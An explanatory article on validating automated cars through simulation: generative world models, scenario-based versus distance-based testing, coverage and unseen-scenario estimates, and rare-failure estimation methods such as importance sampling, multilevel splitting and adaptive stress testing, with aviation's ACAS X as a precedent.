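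Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces lidar data as well as camera images. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), most generative models work mainly with images, although production cars routinely combine cameras with lidar and radar. Waymo's engineers can change the tested car's route, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's announcement shows simulations of a tornado, a flooded street and an encounter with an elephant.

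These demonstrations show that the model can produce such scenes. Waymo also claims high fidelity and better consistency than reconstruction on new routes, but the announcement gives no measurements for either. Waymo presents the ability to explore situations that its fleet has never observed as an advantage. The model would be most useful for those situations, but its fidelity is also hardest to check there, because Waymo has no lidar recordings of its own to compare with the generated data.

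Errors can also grow during closed-loop testing. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a world model connected to Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model from NVIDIA. The driving model acts on generated images, and the world model generates the next images from its own earlier ones and the car's new path. If the world model draws the merging vehicle slightly too far away, the driving model brakes slightly too late, and the next images continue from a scene that contains both errors. Mismatches between the simulated and real cameras can also cause errors. *ZYT-World* (2026) lists the number of cameras and their calibration, resolution and pixel statistics as properties that should match the production car. Otherwise, the mismatch itself may cause the tested software to misread the scene.

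Developers often measure the quality of generated video with scores such as the Fréchet video distance (FVD). A neural network summarises the visual features of a set of generated clips and a set of real ones, and a formula compares the two sets. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses FVD and a similar score for single images, and reports results competitive with earlier models on 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The carmaker also uses the model for closed-loop tests of its own driving software. A good score means that the generated clips look like real ones as a group, but a merging vehicle in a particular clip can still be a metre too far away or appear a few frames too early.

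Tests with robots suggest that this is a practical problem. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video models by letting simulated robots use them to plan, and found large gaps between how good the videos looked and how often the robots completed their tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review that also questions whether a better FVD means a better simulator, describes a stricter test called RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the robot's actions from a generated video and executes them physically to check whether they are possible. A comparable test for a cut-in would check whether the driving software brakes at the same moment for generated images as for real ones, which would reveal more about the simulator than judging how its images look.

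### Randomness and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty enter a simulation. The first is randomness in the world. Drivers vary, so even someone who knew everything about traffic in general couldn't say how large the next gap between cars will be. A simulator should reproduce this randomness by drawing a different gap in each run. The second is ignorance about the world. For example, engineers may not know whether their car's typical reaction time is 1.0 or 1.2 seconds. More runs average out the randomness but don't reduce the engineers' uncertainty about the reaction time.

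Engineers often mistakenly treat the second kind like the first. With the mix of real gaps used earlier, the car crashes in 3.3% of cut-ins if its delay is 1.0 second and in 5.3% if it is 1.2 seconds. If engineers who are unsure of the delay let the simulator pick one of the two at random in each run, the result is 4.3%. A million runs will make that number very precise, but it is wrong whichever delay the car has. It would be more honest to run all the gaps at each delay separately and report both results. The engineers would also see that measuring the delay on a real car would help them more than another million runs.

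The frequency of rare behaviour is usually unknown, and looking at simulated scenes doesn't reveal it. Two simulators could produce equally lifelike cut-ins, but with drivers leaving less than 18 metres in one cut-in out of 20 in the first and one out of 200 in the second. A car that crashes only at those gaps would have a failure probability ten times higher in the first simulator. An engineer could watch clips from both without finding an unrealistic one, because the simulators differ in how often each scene occurs, which no single clip can show. Yan and colleagues give a similar example at a roundabout, where a small error in the distribution of distances between vehicles makes an automated car look safer than it is.

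Generative models add to this problem because their developers deliberately change the mix of scenes in the training data. NVIDIA's researchers thinned out repetitive clips, such as straight highway driving, and gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users. This makes sense for generating realistic snowstorms, but the training data then no longer show how common snowstorms are. Engineers who request a rare scene, such as one with an elephant, need another source to estimate how often it occurs.

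Recordings of real traffic can contain too few rare events to show whether a model reproduces them at the right rate. If one cut-in in 10,000 is reckless, a recording of 1,000 cut-ins has a 90% chance of containing none. A model that learns from this recording could leave reckless drivers out or produce them ten times too often, and match the recording about equally well in both cases. Yan and colleagues could correct their crash rate because they had five years of police reports on that one roundabout. They note that most public driving datasets contain no crashes or other safety-critical events.

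## Which scenarios are tested, and when are there enough?

A simulator can run only the situations that somebody has described, so engineers need a supply of descriptions. *Road vehicles* (2025), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 34505, lists nine sources, some of which overlap. Engineers can pick situations out of traffic recorded from cars, drones or the roadside, or reconstruct crashes from police and insurance records. They can also create scenarios through a hazard analysis, in which they work out what could go wrong and how, or by changing the numbers in an existing scenario. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the related standard ISO 34502, also mentions traffic rules and local driving customs. For instance, a rule that merging drivers must give way suggests a test in which one of them doesn't.

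Every source of test scenarios has gaps. Recorded traffic shows how often situations occur but contains few crashes. Crash records cover many crashes, but mostly those of human drivers, whose mistakes differ from a computer's. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Human drivers rarely make that mistake, so crash records would be unlikely to suggest testing for it.

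The hazard analysis in ISO 34502 would probably have missed it too. The standard, which covers only motorways, tells engineers to look for "risk factors", meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They account for general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leave the weaknesses of a particular neural network to a separate analysis of the system. This lets them reuse the resulting scenarios for different cars. ISO 34502 also advises them to consider combinations of mild risk factors, such as snow, poor light and an aggressive cut-in, which can be very dangerous together.

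### From a sentence to a test

In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The table applies them to the cut-in, using invented ranges.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional: everyday language | A slower car moves into the automated car's lane, just ahead of it. |
| Abstract: a machine-readable description | Car B starts in the lane next to car A, drives more slowly than A, and ends up in A's lane in front of A. |
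| Logical: a range for each quantity | The gap is 10 to 50 metres, the closing speed 0 to 15 metres per second, and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds. |
| Concrete: one value for each quantity | The gap is 20 metres, the closing speed 10 metres per second, and the lane change takes 3 seconds. |

A concrete scenario doesn't include pass/fail criteria, so ISO 34505 defines a test case, which adds them along with the steps and the test platform. For the cut-in, the engineers might run the real driving software in a simulator and pass the car if the two vehicles don't touch.

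A good test for one version of the software can be useless for the next. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of an automated car that moves into a gap between two others and leaves too little distance. The developers make the next version more cautious, and it never changes lanes in the same test. Because the test no longer examines lane changes, the engineers have to derive new concrete scenarios from the same logical scenario.

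ISO 34502 also requires engineers to state what the tests should show. The objective can be a limit on how often something happens, for example that a certain dangerous behaviour does not occur during a given number of hours. It can also be a comparison with a model driver, in which the car must prevent every accident that a competent and careful human could prevent. If a car cuts in 12 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a driver braking at 6 metres per second squared would have to react in under 0.4 seconds to avoid a collision, so a crash would probably not count against the automated car. Engineers can use this comparison to judge each scenario without knowing how common it is, but they can't get a crash rate from it.

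The engineers must then choose test scenarios that "sufficiently" cover the relevant situations, assign each one to a suitable platform and run them all. The requirement sets no number for "sufficient", but coverage must be enough to support the safety argument. Under ISO 34505, they also check afterwards whether each test ran as specified, whether the simulation was valid and how likely the scenario is in reality. The first check matters in closed-loop tests because a car that slows early may meet the cut-in at 25 metres instead of the specified 20. Finally, they check coverage, for which the standard gives recommendations rather than requirements. Some regulators have their own coverage rules.

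### Adding up the results

Engineers who know how often each scenario occurs can combine the separate results into an overall rate. If scenario *i* has exposure *eᵢ* and the car fails in it with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of failures per kilometre is

*e*₁*p*₁ + *e*₂*p*₂ + … + *eₙpₙ*.

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Exposure per million km | Failure probability | Expected collisions per million km |
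|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in with a gap over 30 metres | 19,900 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Cut-in with a gap under 30 metres | 100 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 500 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Lost load in the lane | 5 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian on the motorway | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.40 |

The car would have one collision every 2.5 million kilometres. Half of its collisions would come from close cut-ins, although these make up only 0.5% of all cut-ins. Suppose the engineers counted 100 close cut-ins per million kilometres on a quiet motorway, but there are 400 on the roads where customers will drive. Close cut-ins would then cause 0.8 collisions per million kilometres, and the total would rise to 1.0. That is two and a half times the original estimate, with the same car and the same simulator.

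An error in an exposure changes the total by the size of the error times the failure probability. Miscounting the wide cut-ins by 10%, or almost 2,000 per million kilometres, changes the total by only 0.002, whereas one additional pedestrian per million kilometres changes it by 0.1. The rare scenarios are also the hardest to count, because a recording can easily contain none of them.

The scenarios in the sum also must not overlap, or the engineers will count some collisions twice. Within each row, the failure probability must reflect the real mix of gaps and speeds, not a deliberately difficult one. Roads also change, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so exposures measured before roadworks may be wrong during them. Finally, the table needs one row to cover all the situations that nobody has listed, and the engineers know neither its exposure nor its failure probability.

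### Measures of coverage

The simplest measure of coverage divides each range in a logical scenario into steps and counts how many combinations the engineers have tested. Ten values for each of the three quantities in the cut-in make 1,000 combinations. Adding the road's slope and grip, the light and the other car's braking, also with ten values each, raises the total to ten million.

The steps are also arbitrary. Engineers who test gaps every 5 metres can report 100% coverage and still miss a fault that appears only between 21 and 24 metres. Zhao and colleagues add that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures what engineers have tried, not how often the car will fail. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) compared existing test methods for effectiveness and validity and found that many did not satisfy both.

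Engineers use other measures to check whether they have collected enough kinds of scenario. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios taken from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts recorded driving into classes and divides the number of classes observed by the number that the classification allows. Each rare event added to a class, such as fog during a close cut-in by a lorry, increases the amount of driving needed to record even one example.

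Both approaches depend on someone having named the relevant features. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods that describe scenarios with tags chosen by experts. If nobody has created a tag for a vehicle driving the wrong way, the score doesn't drop when the data contains no such vehicle.

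### Estimating what nobody has seen

Hauer and colleagues try to work out when engineers can stop looking for new types of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many stickers a child has to buy to complete an album. They count how often each known type occurs in recorded driving and add an imaginary undiscovered type with probability *p*_new. A computer then repeatedly draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, which shows how many recordings the engineers would need for a given level of confidence. The engineers can stop if they already have more recordings than that and no new type has appeared.

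In one example with invented frequencies, engineers have 50,000 recorded scenarios of 45 types. To be 99% sure of seeing every type, including an undiscovered one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, they need 46,561 scenarios, so they have enough. If the undiscovered type had a probability of 1 in 100,000, they would need about half a million.

The number of known types made almost no difference to these results, because the rarest type determines how long the collection takes. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, the calculation is nearly the same as the earlier one for a clean test record, except that 99% confidence requires 4.6 instead of 3. The engineers need about 4.6/*p*_new recordings, or 46,000 in the example. The 99% is the chance that the engineers would have seen the imaginary type if it existed. Hauer and colleagues misinterpret it as the probability that no such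 type exists.

The engineers also have to choose *p*_new, which Hauer and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to do well. They also warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. A complete list of types doesn't show that the engineers have tested each type thoroughly, because one harmless cut-in at 50 metres is enough to put "cut-in" on the list.

The result also depends on how finely engineers divide traffic into types. If "driving" is the only type, any recording counts as complete. Roßberg and colleagues used a neural network to sort recorded motorway traffic into different numbers of categories. They describe a trade-off in which the situations within finer categories are more alike, but filling those categories requires more data.

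A second method estimates the total share of situations that belong to unseen types. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the missing probability mass and illustrates it with an urn: what is the chance that the next ball has a colour that nobody has drawn yet? The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, is

*f*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. To see why this works, take one recorded scenario out of the collection and check whether its type still occurs among the others. It is missing only if it occurred once, so the share of such scenarios shows how often a new recording adds a new type. If 120 types occur once each in 10,000 recordings, about 1.2% of future scenarios will be of a type not yet in the collection.

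*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types that occur too rarely to learn from, for instance fewer than five times. The paper tests it on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on vehicles. In one set of sensor data, classifying by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity raised the number of types from 14 to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability fell in types with fewer than five examples. The paper calculates that figure from the recorded frequencies, which give unseen types a probability of zero, so it describes how thinly the data are spread and is not a Good-Turing estimate.

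The share of scenarios that are new to the engineers measures how often the car will meet such scenarios, not how often it will fail in them. If 1.2% of scenarios are new and the car fails in one of every thousand of those, they add 12 failures per million scenarios. A car that slows down whenever it is unsure might fail much less often, but the recordings can't show that.

### A heavy tail of surprises

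In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argues that rare situations may be too numerous to deal with one at a time. The slides compare two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its developers have seen each one about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Its developers see only 1% of them in a billion miles, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

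Both test fleets report about 1,000 surprises, so developers can't tell from the total which car they have, but they can from the Good-Turing estimate. The first fleet meets the same surprises repeatedly, and hardly any occur only once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 occur only once, which correctly implies that 99% of the risk from surprises is still unseen. Developers can therefore check for a heavy tail by recording whether surprises repeat, if they can agree on what counts as the same surprise. Koopman's example shows what a heavy tail would do but doesn't establish that traffic has one, and the phrase has a question mark after it in the 2018 slides.

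These calculations assume that surprises arrive independently. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives examples that don't, such as Halloween costumes, a blizzard, or a clock change that affects every car at once. A test programme that runs from March to September won't encounter Halloween costumes however many miles it covers, and on 31 October the whole fleet may encounter them before anyone can supply a fix.

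Koopman concludes that a car has to recognise when a situation is new and stay safe in it. In the more recent essay, he says robotaxi companies already rely on this ability, because their cars request help from remote human assistants. But a neural network tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and may not call for help. Engineers can test whether a car recognises and safely handles the unfamiliar by including objects that the developers have never seen. ISO 34502 similarly suggests that randomly selected scenarios can support a safety argument about unknown hazards.

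### Scenarios or distance?

Many developers prefer to test selected scenarios because accumulating enough distance takes too long. Zhao and colleagues object that scenario-based testing has no agreed rule for when to stop, no estimate of the remaining risk, and no proof that it makes cars safer than the same amount of random testing would.

The debate over distance-based and scenario-based testing draws on an older one about software. Distance-based testing resembles random testing, in which situations turn up as often as in real use. Scenario-based testing resembles partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try some from each. It may find more faults, but not necessarily the ones that matter most. Edward Adams found in 1980 that over 60% of the faults in large IBM systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure on average once in 5,000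 years of operation. Finding a hundred of these may improve safety less than finding one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show that either method can win. Take 100 types of scenario and a budget of 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testers run each type 100 times, while distance-based testers take the types as they come. The car has one fault, which makes it fail in 1% of close cut-ins and nowhere else. With these invented numbers, the chances of finding the fault are:

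| Share of close cut-ins among all scenarios | Scenario-based testing | Distance-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | 63% | almost 100% |

Scenario-based testing does better if the dangerous type is rarer than the average type. But a missed fault in the bottom row causes a failure in one scenario out of 500, compared with one in a million in the top row. If a fault can appear in any scenario, such as misreading images in low sun, scenario-based testing does better only if its tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does. Hauer and colleagues, who favour scenario-based testing, also accept that dividing up the situations is not generally better than choosing them at random unless the testers have a good idea of where failures are likely.

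The model assumes that every repair works and causes no new faults, and it treats all failures as equally serious, although a rare one may be fatal. In a fleet of 10,000 cars operating continuously, one of Adams's 5,000-year bugs would cause two failures a year, and a thousand such bugs would cause 2,000. Finding any one of them does little to improve safety, as in Koopman's second example, but together they may cause most of the harm.

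Supporters of scenario-based testing can also reply that a system rarely meets severe situations just by driving long distances. The assurance company DNV, in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, points out that when tests are drawn at random from normal operation, almost all of them may cover safe cases. At the exposure rate in the earlier table, a fleet would have to drive 200 million kilometres to meet 100 pedestrians on a motorway.

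The exposure sum uses both methods, taking exposures from recorded distance and failure probabilities from staged tests. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario-based tests can estimate the remaining risk this way, and they think the stopping rule should depend on how much risk the assessor will tolerate. Suppose she wants to limit each row of the table to 0.1 collisions per million kilometres, and her tests produce no failures. Since *n* runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 3/*n*, she needs about 600,000 runs for the wide cut-ins, 3,000 for the close ones and only 15 for the pedestrian. If she considers hitting a pedestrian 100 times as serious as an average collision, she needs 1,500 pedestrian runs.

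She can't test situations that nobody has listed, so she has to assume the car might fail in all of them. To keep that row within the same limit, she needs 30 million kilometres of representative recorded traffic in which every situation was already on the list.

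## How can simulation find and count very rare failures?

To add up risk across scenarios, engineers need a failure probability for each one, and for a well-developed car some of these are tiny. Suppose a simulated car collides in about one cut-in out of a million. The simplest way to measure this, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw cut-ins at random from the stated mix of traffic, run each one and count the collisions. In *n* runs the engineers expect *np* collisions, and chance typically moves that count up or down by √(*np*). The relative standard error, which is the typical random error as a share of the result, is therefore

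√(*np*)/(*np*) = 1/√(*np*).

Engineers need to observe 100 collisions to estimate *p*, the probability of a collision in one run, with an error of 10%. If *p* = 10⁻⁶, that requires 10⁸ runs. At ten seconds per run, these would take one computer 32 years, or 1,000 computers 12 days. Engineers would have to repeat the count for the next software version.

Almost all of those runs would show a car coping with an easy cut-in. Engineers can skip most of them by concentrating on dangerous ones, but how they should do this depends on what they want to know. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In a set of NASA slides, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023)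 warn that probabilities may be misleading once testers speed up testing.

### Importance sampling

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 involves a reckless driver. Engineers could put reckless drivers in half of their runs, which is 500 times too often, and then count each resulting collision as 1/500 of a collision. This is importance sampling. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability of situation *x* in the simulated traffic and *g*(*x*) for its probability in the tests. The estimate from *n* runs is

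*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) · 1{failure in run *i*}, where *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

The weight *w* cancels the distortion. A situation that is 500 times more common in the tests than in ordinary traffic gets a weight of 1/500, so on average it contributes as much to the estimate as it would in ordinary traffic. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any *g* that gives a nonzero probability to every situation in which the car can fail.

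For a worked example, combine the gap and the closing speed into a single severity score that follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car collides if the severity is above 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The engineers draw severities from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75, so about half of their runs end in a collision. Dividing one curve by the other gives the weight

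*w*(*x*) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75*x*).

A collision at a severity of 4.75 counts as 0.0000126 of a collision, while one at 5.75 counts as only 0.00000011 because cut-ins that severe are much rarer in ordinary traffic.

The number of runs depends on how much the result of a single run varies. The average of its square is

e^(4.75²) · Pr(*Z* > 9.5) = 6.60 × 10⁻¹²,

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. Subtracting *p*², which is 1.03 × 10⁻¹², gives the variance, and dividing that by *p*² gives 5.4. For a relative standard error of 10%, the engineers divide again by 0.1² and get about 540 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need 98 million for the same precision, roughly 180,000 times as many.

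### How a bad choice hides failures

Making the tests too dangerous makes the estimate unreliable. If engineers centre the bell curve on 9, practically every run ends in a collision, but most of these cut-ins are so extreme that they almost never happen in ordinary traffic. More than 92% of the collisions in ordinary traffic come from cut-ins with a severity between 4.75 and 5.25, and the tests produce such a cut-in only about once in 13,000 runs. If the engineers do 540 runs, there is a 96% chance that none falls in that range. The estimate then averages about 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is 13 times too low. In the other 4% of cases, a single run with a huge weight makes the estimate far too high. The method is still unbiased, but its estimates are correct only when averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

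Engineers can also miss a type of failure completely. Suppose the car also collides when glare from the sun, measured on a similar scale and independent of the cut-in's severity, exceeds 4.5. Glare this strong has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the car's total failure probability is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers who don't know about the glare problem make the cut-ins more severe and leave the light as it is. Their 540 runs have a 99.8% chance of containing no glare collision, and they report a failure probability of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%, when the true figure is more than four times as high.

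Corso and colleagues list warning signs of a poor sampling distribution, such as large weights or a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. When tests are too extreme, a few runs supply almost the whole estimate, and these signs can reveal that. They don't reveal the glare problem, because a failure that never occurred has no weight. The survey also mentions remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the result with a plain Monte Carlo estimate. These reduce the error from an occasional huge weight, but even ten times as many runs would probably not include a glare collision.

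### The cross-entropy method

In the ideal sampling distribution, every run would be a failure and the failures would occur in their natural proportions. Each run would then have a weight of exactly *p*, the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to determine it. But engineers can't construct this distribution without already knowing *p* and which situations cause failures, so they use algorithms that approach it in stages.

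The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by danger and set a threshold that only a fixed share of them exceed, often between 1% and 20%.
3. Weight the runs beyond the threshold by *f*/*g*, and fit a new distribution from the family to them.
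4. Stop once the threshold reaches actual failure, and use fresh runs from the final distribution to estimate the probability.

The fitting step makes the new distribution differ as little as possible from the ideal one, using a standard measure of difference called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the severity example, with a share of 10% and batches large enough that chance variation is negligible, the centre moves as follows.

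| Round | Centre of the tests | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.94 |

With 1,000 runs per round, the search takes 4,000 runs and the final estimate takes about 540 more. The engineers don't need to know in advance that collisions start at 4.75.

Engineers still have to choose the family of distributions. A single bell curve shifted towards severe cut-ins would miss failures involving glare, and one wide enough to cover both would waste many runs on harmless situations. Engineers can combine several bell curves, but then they have more numbers to fit and need examples of each kind of failure to fit them. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) argues that this kind of learning is not guaranteed to converge and that the resulting estimates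 can have unbounded error.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, divides a rare failure into a series of fairly common steps and doesn't require a family of distributions. For a cut-in to end in a collision, it must first be among the most dangerous 10%, then among the most dangerous 10% of those, and so on. The failure probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, so six steps of one in ten give one in a million.

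The algorithm simulates a batch of ordinary cut-ins, ranks them by how close they came to a collision, and discards the safest 90%. This cutoff becomes the danger threshold. The algorithm then refills the batch with copies of the survivors and changes each copy slightly at random, for example by shortening the gap. It simulates each changed cut-in and rejects the change if the result is less dangerous than the threshold. It also accepts changes towards rarer situations less often, which keeps common and rare situations in their natural proportions. These steps repeat until the threshold reaches an actual collision.

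With six levels, splitting needs about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,000 in total, to reach a relative standard error of 10% if all the copies are independent. In practice the number is several times higher, because copies resemble their parents and every random change requires another simulation. Splitting needs more runs than importance sampling in the one-dimensional example, but its advantage is in problems with many quantities, where Corso and colleagues say it scales better than the cross-entropy method.

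Splitting needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, because recording only whether a collision occurred doesn't show which of two safe runs was more dangerous. The smallest distance between the vehicles is a common choice. For more complicated requirements, engineers can write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities over time, and calculate the margin by which each run satisfied it. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* combines splitting with this kind of score.

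*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) argues that splitting can efficiently discover very different kinds of failure because it doesn't assume they all follow one pattern. But it can still miss one kind. If the car keeps a normal distance until glare blinds it completely, runs with moderately strong glare don't look dangerous. The algorithm then fills its batch with close cut-ins and discards the runs that might have led to a glare collision, so the engineers get a stable estimate that leaves out the larger part of the risk.

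### Adaptive stress testing

For falsification, engineers can search for the most dangerous run. They might use simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a scenario, keeps those that bring the car closer to a collision, and occasionally accepts a change that makes the run safer to avoid getting stuck. But the search may end with a collision so bizarre that the engineers have no reason to fix it, such as one where four drivers swerve at the car at once.

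Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely path to a failure. It treats a simulation as a series of small random events. An algorithm chooses these events and learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a method called reinforcement learning. At each time step, the reward is the logarithm of the chosen event's probability, and a run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one. Suppose a car crashes either after three slightly late reactions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after one sudden swerve with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The algorithm should find the late reactions, whose combined probability is 1 in 1,000 if they are independent.

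Searching these paths is difficult because each step multiplies the number of possibilities. One common algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of the events it has tried. It follows a promising branch, adds a new event, completes the run at random and updates its reward estimates for every branch on that path. It therefore searches high-reward parts of the tree more often, but it may still stop before finding the most likely failure.

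Even if the search finds the most likely path to failure, the total probability of failure includes every other path too. One crash might happen along a single path with a probability of 10⁻⁸, while another might happen along any of a million paths, each with a probability of 10⁻¹². The second crash is then 100 times as likely overall. Engineers can use adaptive stress testing to decide what to repair, but they need another method to estimate the risk.

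| Method | What it produces | Does it estimate a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | failures in their natural proportions | yes, but slowly |
| Falsification by optimisation | any failure | no |
| Adaptive stress testing | likely paths to failure | no |
| Importance sampling, including cross-entropy | weighted failures | yes, if the tests reach every important kind of failure |
| Multilevel splitting | failures reached through increasingly dangerous runs | yes, if the levels lead to every important kind of failure |

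*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook available as a free PDF in 2025, makes the same division. It covers falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities separately, before formal methods, which try to prove what a system can and cannot do. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, applied algorithms from the book to a scenario where two aircraft are on a collision course and a series of observation errors misleads the controller.

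### The aviation precedent

Aviation engineers used these methods on a real safety system before most of the work on cars. That system, ACAS X, tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft and is intended to replace the older TCAS. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the failure to look for is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Such events are too rare for engineers to wait for them in real flights.

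ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, was assessed on encounter models, which researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar recordings of air traffic. An encounter model contains the frequencies of different starting positions and speeds, and of the ways aircraft turn, climb and descend over time. A program uses these frequencies to generate new encounters and simulates each one with and without the system. If 1,000 near mid-air collisions occur without the system and 100 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. The simulation also needs a model of how quickly pilots follow the system's instructions, since a perfect instruction doesn't help if the pilot reacts too late.

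The stress tests searched for failures in this kind of simulation. The simulator included models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, and was too complicated for the search algorithm to control each part directly. Instead, the algorithm chose the seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its "random" values. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the algorithm could return to a promising one and change what happened next without access to the simulator's internal state.

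*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the search found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, which the researchers passed on to its developers. They also ran a differential version of the search to compare ACAS X with a baseline, TCAS, and became more confident that ACAS X would be considerably safer. The results contributed to the certification case that led RTCA, an American aviation standards body, to accept the system.

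The stress tests supplied only part of that case, and a search that finds few failures unique to the new system cannot by itself show how much safer that system is. The frequencies came from the encounter models, which are easier to build for aircraft than for cars. An aircraft encounter usually involves only two or three aircraft, and radar records their paths fairly uniformly, while a driverless car may have to deal with a dozen road users and any objects lying on the road.

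### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Importance sampling is harder in road traffic because other drivers make new decisions throughout a test. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each step's weight typically varies by 10% up or down, then over 1,000 steps the product typically varies by a factor of about 24 in either direction, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that existing approaches do not scale to such long sequences with many possible states. They let the sampling distribution depend on the current situation.

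Under Corso and colleagues' ideal rule, the tester makes each action more common in proportion to how much it raises the chance of an eventual failure. If another car cutting in would raise the chance of a crash from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it should happen 100 times as often as usual. The tester rarely knows these chances, but a neural network can learn to approximate the rule.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt on cars, and comes from the Michigan group that built the roundabout simulation. Its simulated traffic drives normally almost all the time. A formula picks out the vehicle that could most endanger the tested car and the manoeuvre it would use, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre. The program records how much more or less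 likely each action was than in normal traffic and uses this to weight any crash. An action whose probability is unchanged has a weight of exactly 1, so most steps add no variation to the crash's weight.

Training the network was difficult because nearly all the training data came from uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore used a method they call dense reinforcement learning, which removes the moments when nothing another driver did could noticeably affect the risk of a crash and connects the remaining ones. In a separate experiment, a network controlled eight nearby vehicles and was trained only to cause crashes. The method removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

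In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. The researchers counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Simulated environment | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three lanes, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
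| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

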